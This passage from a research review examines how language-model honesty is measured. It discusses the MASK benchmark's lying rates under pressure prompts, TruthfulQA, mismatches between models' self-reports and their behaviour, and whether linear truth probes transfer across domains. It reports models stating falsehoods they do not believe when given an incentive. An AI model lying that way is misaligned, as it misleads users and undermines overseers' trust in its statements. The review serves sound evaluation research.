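The corrected correlation also depends on how the researcher estimated reliability. Scoring the same answers twice might give a reliability of 0.90, because it captures only the judge's inconsistency. Asking new questions and collecting new answers might give 0.64. Applied to both measures, the first figure corrects an observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.44, and the second corrects it to 0.625. The second figure is the relevant one for a claim about honesty in general. Reliability estimates that are too low inflate the corrected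 correlation. For example, reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.40 would turn 0.40 into 1.15, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

Correcting a correlation for noise in the test widens its confidence interval by the same factor as it raises the correlation. With 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.40 runs from about 0.01 to 0.69. After correction it runs from 0.01 to 1.07, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no relationship to a perfect one. The corrected correlation is also the wrong figure for anyone who has to rely on the actual, noisy test.

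Correcting only some of the cells in a matrix for unreliability would bias the comparison, and correcting all of them can change the conclusion. Suppose the multiple-choice tests in the two-by-two example have a reliability of 0.95 and the free-text tests 0.80. After correction, the two honesty tests correlate at 0.63. Honesty and accuracy also correlate at 0.63 within multiple choice, so tests that share a trait correlate as strongly there as tests that share a method. Within free text, honesty and accuracy correlate at 0.75, which exceeds the correlation between the two honesty tests by a wider margin than before correction.

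### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

MASK scores honesty separately from accuracy. Ren and colleagues collected 1,500 examples and kept 500 private to detect overfitting. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps.

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state a falsehood without ordering it to lie. A prompt on this topic might ask for a press statement on behalf of a politician who has boasted that poverty is almost gone.
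2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. For yes/no propositions it also answers two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
3. An AI judge translates every response into a value of the proposition. The judge has to be strict, so "some people say" doesn't count as taking a position.
4. A program compares the pressured statement with the belief, which gives honesty, and the belief with the truth, which gives accuracy.

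When the prompt supplies the facts, the second step is unnecessary. Ren and colleagues chose situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, rather than checking separately whether the model intends to deceive.

When 150 examples were relabelled by hand, the final verdicts agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. GPT-4o was also taken out of its role after each response and asked whether it had lied. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. A system prompt asking for honesty raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 points, as it should if the test measures honesty.

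Another check comes closer to testing convergent validity. Ren and colleagues had models choose between outcomes, including honest acts such as returning a lost wallet and dishonest ones such as falsifying a financial report, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued honesty. Models that valued it more lied less on MASK. The correlation was −0.52, and somewhat stronger after excluding cases in which a model had no clear belief. Ren and colleagues left out models whose choices were too inconsistent to score, and those models may behave differently.

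Across 27 models from five families, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but also to lie more. Training compute had a rank correlation of +0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Even if the 27 models were independent, the honesty correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.8 and −0.3. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that MASK is just another capability test. By contrast, Petrova and Burden's general alignment score correlated at +0.72 with capability.

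### Evasions and missing beliefs

MASK's standard score counts only lies as failures, so a model can pass by evading the question or by having no stable belief to contradict. The published results for five models show how much this affects scores.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Standard score | Honest share of clear cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% | 23.0% |
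| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0% | 44% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% | 72.5% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best standard score of all 32 models in the full results, although it was explicitly honest less often than any other. A model that knows little can rarely lie by MASK's definition. Counting only explicitly honest answers has the opposite bias, because a model can score only on questions where it has a belief. Using the honest share of clear cases avoids both problems, but it compares models on different questions and gives too high a score to a model that evades questions it would otherwise have lied about.

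The choice of honesty score also changes the sign of the correlation with accuracy. Across the 32 models, accuracy correlates at about −0.70 with the standard score, −0.54 with the honest share of clear cases and +0.21 with the share of explicitly honest answers. A strong negative correlation is as bad for discriminant validity as a strong positive one, since at −0.70 accuracy predicts about half of the variance in a score meant to be separate from it.

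Ren and colleagues tested this themselves by dropping the examples on which a model had no belief, which weakened the negative correlation between honesty and compute. The correlation disappeared when they also counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten runs of the same prompt. Small models had looked honest partly because their answers varied between runs. The stricter rule raised the lying rate of Llama 3.2 1B from 13.1% to 35.8% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 26.6% to 42.1%.

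Reporting honest answers, lies, evasions and missing beliefs separately would avoid hiding these choices in one number. Comparing models only on questions where all of them have a clear belief would also help, though it would leave fewer and easier questions. Evasiveness could then be a third trait in the matrix, which would allow a check of Campbell and Fiske's requirement that traits correlate in the same pattern across methods. Probe studies that take their labels from MASK depend on the same choices.

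### MASK results since March 2025

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reran MASK on 21 model configurations, testing some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. It scored only cases where the model had a clear belief and made a clear statement. Claude 4 Sonnet was honest in 93.5% of these cases, o4-mini in 79.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 48.7%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 45.2%. Gemini's beliefs were almost as accurate as Claude 4 Sonnet's (84.5% against 85.4%), so accuracy can't explain their 45-point gap in honesty. Reasoning had no consistent effect, lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty from 74.2% to 69.0% but raising Qwen3-32B's from 45.3% to 52.3%.

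Honesty and accuracy correlate at about +0.3 across these settings, and at +0.14 without Claude 4 Sonnet. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The strong negative relationship in the original results may have depended on very small models, which the Shanghai sample lacks, or newer honesty training may have weakened it.

Both studies tested the same versions of eight models. The shares of clear cases in which these models were honest correlate at about 0.84 between the studies (0.71 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so the two studies rank the models similarly. But the Shanghai figures are 10 to 27 points higher for all eight, perhaps because of a different judge or selection of examples. A rule that requires a certain percentage on MASK before release therefore also has to specify the examples, the judge and how evasions are treated.

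Newer results still show a spread between models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model from Meta, most models scored around 45% on honesty, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) compared models' MASK scores with how often they won a social deduction game as the impostor, who has to deceive the other players over many moves. Across 12 models that process images as well as text, the two had no significant relationship. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on MASK and still won about as often as the average model. With 12 models, only a correlation beyond about 0.58 would have been significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Winning also requires skill at deception, whereas MASK measures willingness to lie, so a weak correlation is roughly what we would expect if MASK has discriminant validity.

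### TruthfulQA and general capability

When Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA in 2022, larger models scored worse on it because they repeated popular misconceptions more often. By the 2024 *Safetywashing* study, more capable models scored higher. Meanwhile, developers had been using such tests as evidence of honesty. Ren and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2023 description of its honesty evaluations, which tested whether models were "providing accurate and factual information".

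More recent data also place TruthfulQA among tests of knowledge. Desai and colleagues group it with a general knowledge exam, a medical exam and a set of elementary science questions. For pairs of benchmarks within this group, giving each model two separate scores instead of one improved the AUROC of predicted answers by only 0.002 on average, compared with 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The 0.002 is an average over the whole group, so the gain for TruthfulQA itself could differ somewhat, but a separate trait of truthfulness would probably add little to the predictions. Their main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

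This result seems to conflict with the factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, in which TruthfulQA grouped with a test of refusing harmful requests. The two studies used different sets of benchmarks, which may explain the conflict, because TruthfulQA can group with other knowledge tests only if the study includes them. The answer format may also have contributed. Desai and colleagues used the multiple-choice version, which tests whether a model can recognise the right answer, while a judge of free-text answers may also reward caution.

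TruthfulQA is useful for measuring whether a model avoids common errors. But it doesn't establish what the model believes, so it can't distinguish lies from mistakes. Giving the same test in another format would not fix this.

### Self-descriptions against behaviour

Questionnaires seem to be an easy method to add to the matrix. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two personality questionnaires under many different prompts. They required matching scales to correlate with each other more strongly than with other scales, by at least 0.40 on average. The two-by-two example, with a gap of 0.25, would fail this rule. They found the best evidence of validity in larger models trained to follow instructions. But both questionnaires ask models to rate statements about themselves, so the scales could agree because models answer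 questionnaires in a consistent way.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, by Juan Manuel Contreras, compares how models describe themselves with how they behave. Contreras wrote 300 questions about habits that language models have, such as adding disclaimers, and had each of the 25 models answer every question 30 times. The answers formed five factors, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. The models then responded to 20 ordinary requests, five times each. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 responses, though no judge rated models from its own company, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

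| Factor | Self-description and human ratings | Same, corrected for unreliability | Self-description and AI judges | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | | 0.13 | 0.51 |

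People and AI judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to those judgments. Guardedness is the clearest case because it had the most reliable human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity looks like an exception, especially after correction, but the corrected correlation of 0.71 is very uncertain. The human verbosity ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, and the confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing the upper end by √0.31 gives about 1.26, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Self-described verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

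Contreras asked the models about the same habits through direct statements and through short scenarios with four possible actions. The two sets of self-descriptions ranked the models in unrelated orders (a mean correlation of −0.07), a disagreement that high alpha within one format had hidden.

For responsiveness, self-descriptions agreed more with AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). If models share a standard for how a good assistant sounds, it could affect both how they describe themselves and how they grade others, making the two measures less independent than they look. The difference had a p-value of 0.04 and was one of many tests, so it needs replication. Still, a researcher who had validated the questionnaire only against AI judges would have thought the responsiveness scale worked.

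Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, found much closer agreement. They had models play 75 well-known characters and public figures, and measured six personality traits through a questionnaire, multiple-choice scenarios and judged free text. Measurements of the same trait by different methods correlated at 0.73 on average. The same-trait correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests. It exceeded the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in 79% of tests, and those between different traits measured by the same method in 71%. Respectfulness met all three conditions in every test, while creative imagination met the last in only 18%.

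Zhang and colleagues compare personas that one model plays, whereas Contreras compares models in their default character. The prompt that describes a persona shapes both what the persona says about itself and what it does. In a model's default character, the two need not match. An honesty questionnaire might therefore track behaviour when a researcher varies the system prompt but fail to show which company's model is more honest.

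None of Contreras's five factors is honesty, which is also difficult to measure with a questionnaire because a dishonest model can lie about being honest. A model that agrees that it always tells the truth may be honest, dishonest or wrong about itself, and it gets the same score in all three cases. A model that admits to sometimes giving in to insistent users would get a lower score, even though it may be more honest. Developers also train models to present themselves as honest, which would push all their answers towards the top of the scale however they behave.

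Questions about a particular act are easier to check. Researchers could compare GPT-4o's admissions on MASK with what it had just said and with the answers it gave without pressure. A useful self-report test would ask about many such acts, honest and dishonest, and count both false denials and false confessions. Asking again in a fresh conversation, with the transcript attributed to another model, would help distinguish a model that recognises its lie but denies it from one that doesn't recognise the lie.

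## Testing whether a truth probe transfers to other kinds of statement

A truth probe uses a model's activations, so it doesn't rely on the model's self-reports, which may be dishonest. According to the decoding version of the claim, one direction in those activations separates true from false statements on every subject. Researchers test this by training a linear probe on one kind of statement, such as claims about cities, and trying it on another, such as arithmetic. A probe that works only on statements like its training examples may be detecting something other than truth.

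### Why one direction might form at all

Language models learn to predict text, and nobody tells them which statements are true. Ravfogel and colleagues used their toy world, in which a hidden coin decides whether both statements in a text are correct, to show how a truth direction can form anyway. A model that works out from the first statement how the coin landed can predict the second one better. If the coin comes up "true" with probability ρ and there are very many possible answers, the average saving is

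H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This comes to 0.72 bits per text at ρ = 0.8 and only 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

Even the smaller saving was enough for a truth direction to form. At ρ = 0.99, a one-layer transformer (a minimal version of the standard design for language models) memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training and at first predicted the correct answer even in false texts. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly separate true texts from false ones, and around the same time the model became less confident of its memorised answers in false texts. A truth direction also formed at ρ = 0.999, but not when every text was true.

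The direction depends on normalisation, which rescales every activation to a standard length. In the toy model, the vectors for a subject and its stated attribute partly cancel when the attribute is correct. Suppose every statement leaves a common component of length 1, and a false statement adds a mismatch of length 2 at right angles to it, in a different direction each time. Before rescaling, a linear probe can't separate true statements from false ones, because the common component is the same for both and the mismatches share no direction. Rescaling every activation to length 1 leaves the common component at 1 for true statements but shrinks it to 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 for false ones, so a linear probe can then separate them.

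Real models are also sensitive to whether earlier statements were true. After two false sentences, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones. But when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on natural-language facts, they used one relation at a time, such as where people work, so their results don't show whether different relations would share a direction. Their argument gives reason to expect a shared direction mainly among facts that tend to be wrong in the same texts. For example, a conspiracy website may be wrong about both astronomy and medicine, but an arithmetic mistake is weak evidence that the next sentence, about geography, is false.

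### The transfer procedure

A full transfer test has five steps.

1. Collect true and false statements in several domains. The two versions should differ as little as possible, and the model should know the answers.
2. Choose the layer and token from which to take activations.
3. Train one probe on each domain.
4. Test every probe on every domain. The AUROCs go in a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain, and the diagonal uses held-out statements from the training domain.
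5. Train a probe on all the domains but one, and test it on the one left out.

For the second step, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, identified the relevant activations by experiment. They gave Llama 2 a prompt that ended with the claim that Chicago is in Canada, to be labelled TRUE or FALSE. Then they replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a prompt about Toronto and measured how far the answer moved towards TRUE. Apart from activations at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt, the ones that mattered were at the end of the statement, including its full stop. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* uses a method that needs less computation, choosing the layer where the average activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group.

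Researchers should choose the layer without looking at the test domain. With 100 true and 100 false statements, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.04, so if a model's 80 layers behave like 20 independent ones, the best of them will reach about 0.58 by luck. Choosing a probe's sign can cause a similar problem. Some methods find a direction without labels, but *how well do truth probes generalise*, a LessWrong post, still uses labels to set which end of such a direction counts as "true". Making that choice on the test domain guarantees an AUROC of at least 0.5.

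Tests also need to control for wording and topic, because a classifier can predict the labels well without using activations. One task in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) concerns whether an identifier exists in a knowledge base. The identifier alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.98, and adding activations to a strong baseline raised the AUROC by at most 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, where the baseline was weaker, adding activations raised it by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another.

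Differences in question difficulty can mislead in the same way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used three categories of question with correct-answer rates of 62%, 33% and 20%. A probe can predict correctness on such a mixture by recognising the category. Probing hidden states was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prompt-only baseline over all questions, and 2.5 points less accurate on the most obscure ones. Both differences were within the noise.

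Another control trains the probe on a copy of the model with random weights. For statements about classes of animals, probes on the random copy of Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. So the real model's probes weren't relying only on surface wording, which would probably have survived in the random copy. The control can't establish that the direction found in the real model represents truth, though, because training also teaches a model which words go together.

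### Negation

The first disagreement about transfer concerned negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements about several subjects and found that they worked on another subject. Levinstein and Herrmann then tried such probes on negated statements, and accuracy dropped by roughly 20%, according to a later summary in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). A probe that reads a representation of truth should work as well on "Paris is not in Spain" as on "Paris is in France".

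Marks and Tegmark suggested that such probes might combine truth with a second feature, such as how closely two words are associated. In plain statements about cities, a closely associated pair like Paris and France makes the statement true, but in negated statements it makes the statement false.

An example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose true statements always score 2 standard deviations higher than false ones along a truth direction. Along a separate association direction, they score 3 higher in plain statements about cities, 3 lower in negated ones and the same in arithmetic. A probe built from the difference in averages gives the two features weights of 2 and 3 when trained on plain statements. On negated statements, the gap between true and false is then

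(2 × 2 − 3 × 3) / √(2² + 3²) = −1.39

standard deviations. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a gap of d standard deviations gives an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The full table would be:

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on negated cities | Tested on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Negated cities | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
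| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The two kinds of statement in this example share a truth direction that works everywhere, even though the 0.16 seems to prove that they have nothing in common. Training a probe on both kinds cancels the association feature and recovers the shared direction.

Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern in real models. Adding negated statements about cities to the probes' training data improved transfer, mostly to negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Transfer was also better in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

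Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting probable text. In Llama-2-70B, a statement's probability correlates with its truth at +0.85 for plain statements about cities but at −0.63 for negated ones, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where probability and truth conflict. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides probability. They could still have detected whether people commonly believe a statement, because Marks and Tegmark say their uncontroversial examples can't distinguish common belief from truth.

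*Probing the Geometry of Truth* retested negation by training probes on plain statements and testing them on negated ones, using six topics and eight versions of Llama. The probes failed on every topic in both 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They succeeded on four topics in the 13-billion versions of Llama 2 and the 8-billion versions of Llama 3.1, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-tuned version. The paper concludes that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann reported was due to weaker models rather than the probes, and that the separate directions Bürger and colleagues had proposed are less necessary for capable models.

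The trend is plausible, but a probe counts as successful here if its AUROC is above 0.5. A useless probe would pass half the topics on average, and would pass four or more of the six about a third of the time. The extreme results are more informative, because a useless probe would have only a 1 in 64 chance of failing all six topics if the topics were independent. The smallest models may therefore have a systematic reversal like the 0.16 in the table, which would mean their probes relied heavily on association.

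### Why joint training can't prove sharing

If probes fail because they learn the quirks of one dataset, more varied training data should help. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 49 datasets covering 17 tasks and held out three tasks (eight datasets) for testing. These are the accuracies for Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 50% for guessing.

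| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 77.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Eight held-out datasets | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | Eight held-out datasets | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| All datasets, including the one tested | Eight held-out datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Variety mattered far more than quantity. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding more tasks generally raised accuracy.

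The last row is the easiest to misread, because a probe can work on every domain it was trained on even when those domains share no truth direction. For example, five domains could have truth directions d₁ to d₅ that are all at right angles to each other. In each domain, true and false statements are 3 standard deviations apart along that domain's own direction and not separated along the other four. A probe for one domain then has an AUROC of Φ(3/√2) = 0.98 on that domain and 0.50 on the others.

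Now combine the five directions into one of length 1:

u = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / √5

In each of the five domains, the gap between true and false statements along u is 3/√5 = 1.34 standard deviations, so the AUROC is Φ(1.34/√2) = 0.83. One probe therefore works reasonably well in all five domains, even though no two of them share a truth direction. In a sixth domain with its own direction, the probe's AUROC is 0.50, which is chance.

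For comparison, suppose the six directions overlap because they share one component, and the cosine between each pair is 0.25. (The cosine is 1 if two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) Everything else stays the same.

| Probe | Unrelated directions | Partly shared directions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on one domain | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Trained on one domain, tested on another | 0.50 | 0.70 |
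| Trained on five domains, tested on one of the five | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Trained on five domains, tested on the sixth | 0.50 | 0.80 |

A researcher who got 0.83 or 0.91 after joint training couldn't tell which case applied without knowing how strong the separate directions were. The result on the left-out domain shows which one applies. Partial sharing also explains why training on varied domains helps, since averaging over more domains strengthens the shared component relative to the domain-specific parts.

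With 41 unrelated directions instead of five, the combined probe would score only 0.63 if statements in each domain varied as much along the other domains' directions as along their own. Success across dozens of datasets might then be safer evidence than success across five. But if statements about biology hardly vary along the arithmetic direction, that part of the combined probe adds almost the same number to every biology score and hardly affects the probe's performance. In the extreme case, where statements don't vary at all along other domains' directions, the combined probe scores 0.98 in every domain, however many there are.

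The third row of Liu and colleagues' results is therefore the relevant one for judging whether different tasks share features related to truth. Accuracy on held-out tasks was about 70%, well above chance and also above the 65% the model achieved when asked directly whether each answer was correct. Logistic regression gained another ten points when its training data included the tested dataset, probably from features specific to that dataset. The difference in averages gained only one point, but adding one dataset to dozens can hardly change an average, so this small gain is weak evidence that there are no dataset-specific features.

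The probes may transfer between these tasks by detecting something other than truth. Many datasets came without wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write convincing false ones for sets such as TriviaQA. If these differ in style from the original correct answers, a probe could learn that difference in one dataset and detect it in another. Testing on left-out domains can't rule out a cue that all the domains share. The probes also combined activations from many parts of the model, so even a perfect result wouldn't have identified a single direction at one layer.

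### Seven question-answering tasks

The most thorough negative result comes from Azizian and colleagues. They had a model answer questions from seven datasets and used an AI judge to mark each answer right or wrong. TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ), SimpleQA and SQuAD cover general topics, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K cover maths. For each dataset, they trained a probe to predict whether an answer was correct, using the model's activation at the end of the answer. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B, but Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B behaved similarly.

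Probes transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all test recall of facts, but not to or from the biology and maths datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the TriviaQA and NQ pair exceeded 0.7. Pairs with higher cosine similarity also transferred better. The correlation was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on another task.

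The word "orthogonal" in the paper's title is too strong for these cosines. Qwen's activations at this layer have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 would point in quite different directions but would still overlap far more than random directions typically do.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which give most of the 3,584 numbers a weight of zero. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30% of the numbers they used, but most pairs of probes shared less than 15%. This low overlap is limited evidence that the probes detect different things, because when several numbers carry the same information, each sparse probe may keep a different one and drop the rest. Training sparse probes on two halves of a single dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the signal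 is the same.

When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets, the probes lost a substantial amount of AUROC on the seventh, whichever dataset was left out. They then combined the probes for the six other tasks, fitting the weights to the target task, but the combination still did worse than a probe trained on the target from scratch. A system in which a gate selected among 16 small neural networks did no better on the left-out task than a linear probe.

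A single probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as the seven separate probes. Adding up the weights of the separate probes gave about the same result, which Azizian and colleagues take as confirmation that the probes' directions are nearly at right angles. However, seven identical probes would also have passed this check, because their sum has the same direction as each of them.

The results on left-out tasks are stronger evidence, but they bear on two separate questions. If a transferred probe does worse than a probe trained on the target task, this shows that the target probe uses something specific to its task. The evidence that the tasks share something is how far the transferred probe's AUROC stays above 0.5. In the example with partly shared directions, the AUROC on the left-out domain drops from 0.98 to 0.80, which is a substantial loss but still clear evidence of sharing.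 Azizian and colleagues have good evidence against a single direction that fully accounts for truthfulness across tasks, but less against a common component alongside task-specific ones.

The losses are serious for anyone who wants to use such a probe. Azizian and colleagues wanted the probe to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers on a new task. With an ordinary cut-off, it accepted 34% on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious way of setting the cut-off reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

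Other studies also found transfer between similar tasks. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) describes the generalisation of error probes as "skill-specific". In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues used differences in averages to find directions for a science exam, a biology test and TruthfulQA. In three of the five models tested, all three directions were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosines within 0.16 of zero. In one of these models, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction still raised accuracy on the biology test by 20 percentage points over choosing the most probable answer. The biology test's own direction, which came from fewer questions, added nothing, so the low cosine between the two may partly reflect noise. On TruthfulQA, the science direction added only 5 points, while TruthfulQA's own direction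 added more than 40.

The weak transfer to TruthfulQA may have the same cause as the failures on negation. TruthfulQA's false answers are popular misconceptions that often sound familiar, so a probe that relied partly on familiarity would favour them. However, Desai and colleagues found that across models, TruthfulQA scores behave much like scores on knowledge tests.

### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

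A probe can miss an existing truth direction because its training set is confounded, as in the example about cities. Logistic regression can also miss it when truth is unrelated to every other feature in the data. Suppose that sentence length has its own direction, not quite at right angles to the truth direction. Length then adds noise to scores along the truth direction, and logistic regression reduces that noise by tilting the probe away from the truth direction. The tilt improves results on the training domain but may hurt them where length varies differently. Marks and Tegmark therefore recommend using the plain difference in averages. Liu and colleagues' results fit this advice, since that method did slightly better than logistic regression on held-out tasks and much worse when the training data included the tested dataset.

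Different kinds of statement may also need to be probed at different layers. In Llama-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions separating true from false for plain and negated statements about cities are opposite in early layers, at right angles a little later, and aligned later still. A probe trained on one kind and tested on the other at an early layer would have labelled most true statements false and most false ones true. True and false compound statements, such as two claims joined by "and", also become separable at later layers than simple ones do. Azizian and colleagues got similar results at two depths, so a poor choice of layer is less likely to explain their probes' failures, though testing two depths can't rule it out.

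Low accuracy can also come from a misplaced cut-off, which wouldn't affect AUROC. Liu and colleagues report accuracy with a cut-off fixed at zero, so the 54% for the probe trained on TruthfulQA could understate how well its direction transfers.

The most important reason is that Azizian and colleagues label the model's own answers for accuracy, meaning whether they match the facts. When a model gives a wrong answer that it represents as true, a perfect truth direction scores the answer as true, which counts as an error under these labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* draws a similar distinction between refusal and correctness. The model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations have to reflect that, while correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it.

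A model's mistakes can substantially limit a probe's AUROC. Suppose a probe perfectly detects whether a model represents a statement as true, but the model is mistaken about 20% of true statements and 20% of false ones. In a random pair of one true and one false statement, the probe ranks the two correctly 64% of the time, ties them 32% of the time and reverses them 4% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80. The limit may be lower for a model's own answers, because models tend to give answers that they represent as true. A probe trained on one task can exceed the limit by learning which of that task's questions are hard, but this may not help on another task.

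*Probing the Geometry of Truth* offers some support for this explanation. Its probes, trained on simple statements, transferred to questions from the exam MMLU when the researchers supplied both the right and the wrong answers. They generally had higher AUROCs than probes trained on MMLU itself. The researchers also tested a probe on answers that Llama-3.1-8B had generated to TriviaQA questions. Of all the answers, 55% were correct, compared with 64% of those the probe classified as true. Those percentages imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also 65% of the wrong ones. The model may have represented many of the wrong answers as true, in which case a truth direction should accept them. To find out, researchers could repeat Azizian and colleagues' design with supplied answers, using only questions that the model reliably gets right.

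## Comparing truth directions and counting how many there are

Transfer tests show whether a probe works on new statements, but not why. To find out, researchers often compare the probes' directions. If a model has one truth direction, probes trained on cities, arithmetic and biology should all point roughly the same way. Researchers usually measure this with the cosine between two directions, but two probes can have a low cosine and still give statements almost the same scores.

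### Plain and weighted cosines

The cosine of two probe directions is

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A · w_B / (|w_A| |w_B|)

Suppose two probes have directions w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their dot product is 1 − 9 = −8, and each vector has length √10, so their cosine is −8/10 = −0.80. The two probes seem nearly opposite.

Now suppose that activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. In a typical activation, the first axis contributes about 10 to both scores, while the second adds about 3 to one score and subtracts 3 from the other. The probes therefore mostly agree. The Mahalanobis cosine, which Ying and colleagues applied to truth probes, allows for this:

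cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. In the example it has 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

Two probes can give similar scores without both tracking truth. For example, if the first axis records sentence length and the second is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, the weighted cosine is still 0.83, but the AUROC for ranking true statements above false ones is 0.66 for w_A and 0.34 for w_B. A high weighted cosine is evidence of a shared truth direction only if at least one of the probes is accurate on the test data.

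The plain cosine is especially unreliable for large models. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary along fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama-3.3-70B's activations. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores. Suppose two probes share a useful part of length 1, and each also has an arbitrary part of length 3 in dimensions where the activations barely vary. If the arbitrary parts are at right angles to each other, the plain cosine is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, even though the probes' scores are practically identical.

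Ying and colleagues found this pattern in real probes. Most plain cosines between their truth directions were near zero, whether the probes transferred almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.99 from definitions to empirical facts) or poorly (0.60 from sycophancy to definitions). Across all pairs of datasets, the plain cosine explained 56% of the variance in transfer, while the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98%. They argue that the same flaw in the plain cosine explains why Azizian and colleagues found only a weak link between cosines and transfer.

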